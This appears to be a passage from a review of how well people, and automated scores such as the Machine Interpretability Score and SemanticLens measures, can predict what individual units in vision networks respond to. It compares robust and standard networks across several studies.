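Adversarial training probably helps people predict units less by making them more consistent than by bringing the optimised images closer to what the units respond to in photographs. Within each network, both conditions used the same units and differed only in the reference images. If adversarial training had made the units much more consistent, people should have predicted them better from photographs too.

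This supports the view that visualisations are more informative in robust networks, but not the further claim that robust units stand for human concepts, which also conflicts with the counts of object detectors. But the evidence comes from one robust network, and a small improvement in its units could have gone unnoticed.

Two other results suggest caution about visualisations. How well people predicted a unit from visualisations was moderately correlated with how well they predicted it from natural exemplars in a few networks, and unrelated in others. Participants also rated their confidence, and confident answers were usually more accurate with natural exemplars, but with visualisations this was true for at most two networks.

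### Less extreme images

Scores near 80% apply only to the extremes of a unit's range. For each unit, the researchers took the reference images and the new images from the 200 ImageNet training images that activated it most and the 200 that activated it least. The top 200 are less than 0.02% of the training set.

They then made the task harder for two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned pictures, by keeping the same reference images but using less extreme new ones. In the mildest version, the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so only about 1% of images activated the unit more. Scores fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with visualisations. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

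Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no sign that the strongest activations form a separate group with its own meaning, which would have made the harder test unfair. Instead, the number of images fell smoothly as activation rose. The drop in people's accuracy on the harder test is consistent with La Rosa and colleagues' finding that units often match unrelated concepts in different parts of their activation range.

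Units with high scores on the easy task did not reliably keep them on the harder ones. Ranking units by their response to extreme images can therefore mislead readers about which units people understand. The test did not include the robust network, so it is unknown whether people could predict its units' responses any better over a wider range.

### Solving the task by elimination

A participant can also choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the participant can pick the other by elimination.

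To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

This is enough to change a ranking. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored about 83% and the transformer 80%, but the ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its guesswork baseline, while the transformer was about 26 points above its own. Subtracting the baseline is a rough correction, because people may rely less on elimination when they recognise the pattern. Still, a difference of a few points between two networks may not reflect a difference in their units. The control did not include a robust network, so the baseline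 for one is unknown.

### Units compared with other directions

The 2023 study tested only single units, so it also assumed that each feature corresponds to a single unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 481 participants in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. For each of 80 units in a standard ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activated it most and decomposed the layer's activations on them into ten directions. They then chose the direction that was most often strongest. One group of participants predicted what the units respond to, and another did the same for the chosen directions.

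In a second version of the task, they tried to make elimination harder by taking the weakly activating images from the same or related classes as the strongly activating ones, so people could not simply separate fish from dogs. They also ran this version on a VGG-16.

| Task | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
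| VGG-16, matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The first score for single units is close to the 83% in the 2023 study, so that result holds up fairly well. People predicted what the learned directions respond to better than they did for single units in every comparison, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The directions also influenced the networks' answers at least as much as the units did.

People could predict what single units respond to about equally well in ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but they could predict the directions better in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units, with an average Hoyer sparsity of 0.40 against 0.45 for VGG-16, where 1 means that a direction lies along a single unit. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, although a rotation without any overlap between features could have the same effect.

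A similar problem could affect comparisons of robust and standard networks. If adversarial training changes how features are spread over units, scores for single units could differ even when the features are equally easy to recognise, or match even when one network's features are easier to recognise. This experiment does not show whether that happens, because both of its networks were standard.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

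Using people to test every unit in a large network would be too expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing the participants with a computation, and in 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues developed this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score.

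The score uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. With $+$ for strongly activating images and $-$ for weakly activating ones, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

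where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly it approaches certainty. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to human scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 data and report a value of 0.16. They presumably divide by $\alpha$, because multiplying by it would keep every score below 0.66, far lower than the scores they report. For example, the strongly activating new image might have a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other new image has 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.3, and with division by 0.16 the probability is 0.87.

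The score's correlation with people's scores was 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for single units. Even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82 for single units, because each unit had only about 30 answers.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions about units people had not seen. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units, less well on randomly chosen units, and worst on the lowest-scoring units.

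The formula shares some weaknesses with the human task. It uses only extreme images, and the terms for $E^-$ reward elimination. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that networks optimised for such a score might do well on it even if people still could not understand them.

### What the score shows about training

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The most predictable units scored about the same in every model, and the models differed mainly in how many unpredictable units they had. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a moderate correlation of about −0.5.

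In this ranking, which used natural exemplars, the robust ResNet-50 came below the standard one. This makes it less likely that the 2023 study missed an advantage for the robust network because it sampled only 84 units. But both results come from the same robust network and the same kind of test.

Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than batch normalisation layers, but we can infer little from this about training with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation only scales and shifts each channel, so the same images lie at the two ends of the channel's range before and after it. (A negative scale swaps the two ends, but the formula gives the same result either way.) The gap must come from something else, such as the layers' positions in the networks.

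A better test would compare otherwise similar networks trained with and without batch normalisation. The 835 models include VGG-16 with and without it, and more than a dozen ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The scores needed for such a test therefore already exist, but Zimmermann and colleagues do not compare these models with each other.

Wider layers also tended to score higher, especially among convolutional and fully connected layers. But width often increases with depth, and deeper layers scored higher too, apart from a drop near the end. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of width less well than the experiments that widened a single network.

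The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet to see how predictability develops. The average score was above chance even before training, when many units seemed to respond to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy continued to improve.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. They found examples that fit this explanation but did not test it. The robust ResNet-50 did not score higher than the standard one, even though robust networks tend to have more colour and texture detectors, which this explanation suggests might be easier to recognise. A shift towards simpler labels may therefore not be enough to make units more predictable.

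### Clarity, redundancy and polysemanticity

The measures in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* do not involve a choice between two images. Dreyer and colleagues compute them from the vectors that a vision model produces for a unit's top images, cropped to the relevant region. For $n$ images with vectors $v_i$, clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs:

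$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

To measure redundancy, they average each unit's vectors, find the other unit in the layer with the most similar average, and then average these similarities over all units. To measure polysemanticity, they split a unit's images into two clusters and subtract the cosine similarity between the clusters' average vectors from 1.

Clarity alone is not enough, because units with different patterns of similarity among their top images can have the same clarity. Suppose one unit's top images are two of feathers and two of sunsets, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between images from different pairs. Another unit has four loosely related top images, with a similarity of 0.33 between any two. Both units have a clarity of 0.33, but the first has a polysemanticity of 0.89 and the second 0.50.

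Dreyer and colleagues compared their computed measures with the judgements of more than 218 people. The correlations were above 0.74 for clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity between units. The measures were often better than people at picking the odd one out of three concepts, although Dreyer and colleagues note that paid participants may have hurried.

This study checks whether the measures agree with people's impressions of a unit's top images, but not whether people can predict the unit's response to new images. The Machine Interpretability Score estimates that predictability more directly.

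Besides dropout, Dreyer and colleagues tested a sparsity penalty. They added the absolute values of the units' activations to the loss, which encourages most units to stay close to zero for any given picture. The penalty made units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant, and it was the only training choice they highlighted that improved all three measures. It acts on the activations directly, whereas dropout and adversarial training affect them through noise or altered pictures.

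The two automated approaches gave different results for longer training, though the results don't directly contradict each other. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a more extensively trained ResNet-50, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score fell during most of training. Dreyer and colleagues' result covers only the layer just before the class scores, where units that specialise in one class will have similar top images, while the Machine Interpretability Score result is an average over many layers. The networks also had different training recipes. Dreyer and colleagues left adversarial training to future work.

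### Predicting where a feature appears

In the clicking task that Colin and colleagues used on six vision transformers, participants see only one new picture, so they cannot answer by elimination. To explain the differences between the models, the researchers looked for properties associated with high scores.

The best predictor of people's ability to locate a model's features was how local those features were, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More local features also had more accurate written descriptions. The 2023 study, by contrast, found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation map was and its score in the two-choice task. A concentrated response may help more when people have to point to the feature than when they choose between two options.

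Another predictor was how closely a model matched people in judging broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This agreement's correlation with locating features was 0.84 on one dataset, but weaker and not significant on a second. Agreement about fine visual differences showed no clear relationship with locating features. There were only six models, so adding a few more could change any of these correlations considerably.

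Colin and colleagues suggest training networks to have more local features and to group things as people do, but they had not yet tested whether this would make features easier to predict.

Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. None of the six models was adversarially trained. Confidence would be worth measuring alongside accuracy in a robust network, because its clearer visualisations could also make people overestimate how well they understand its units.
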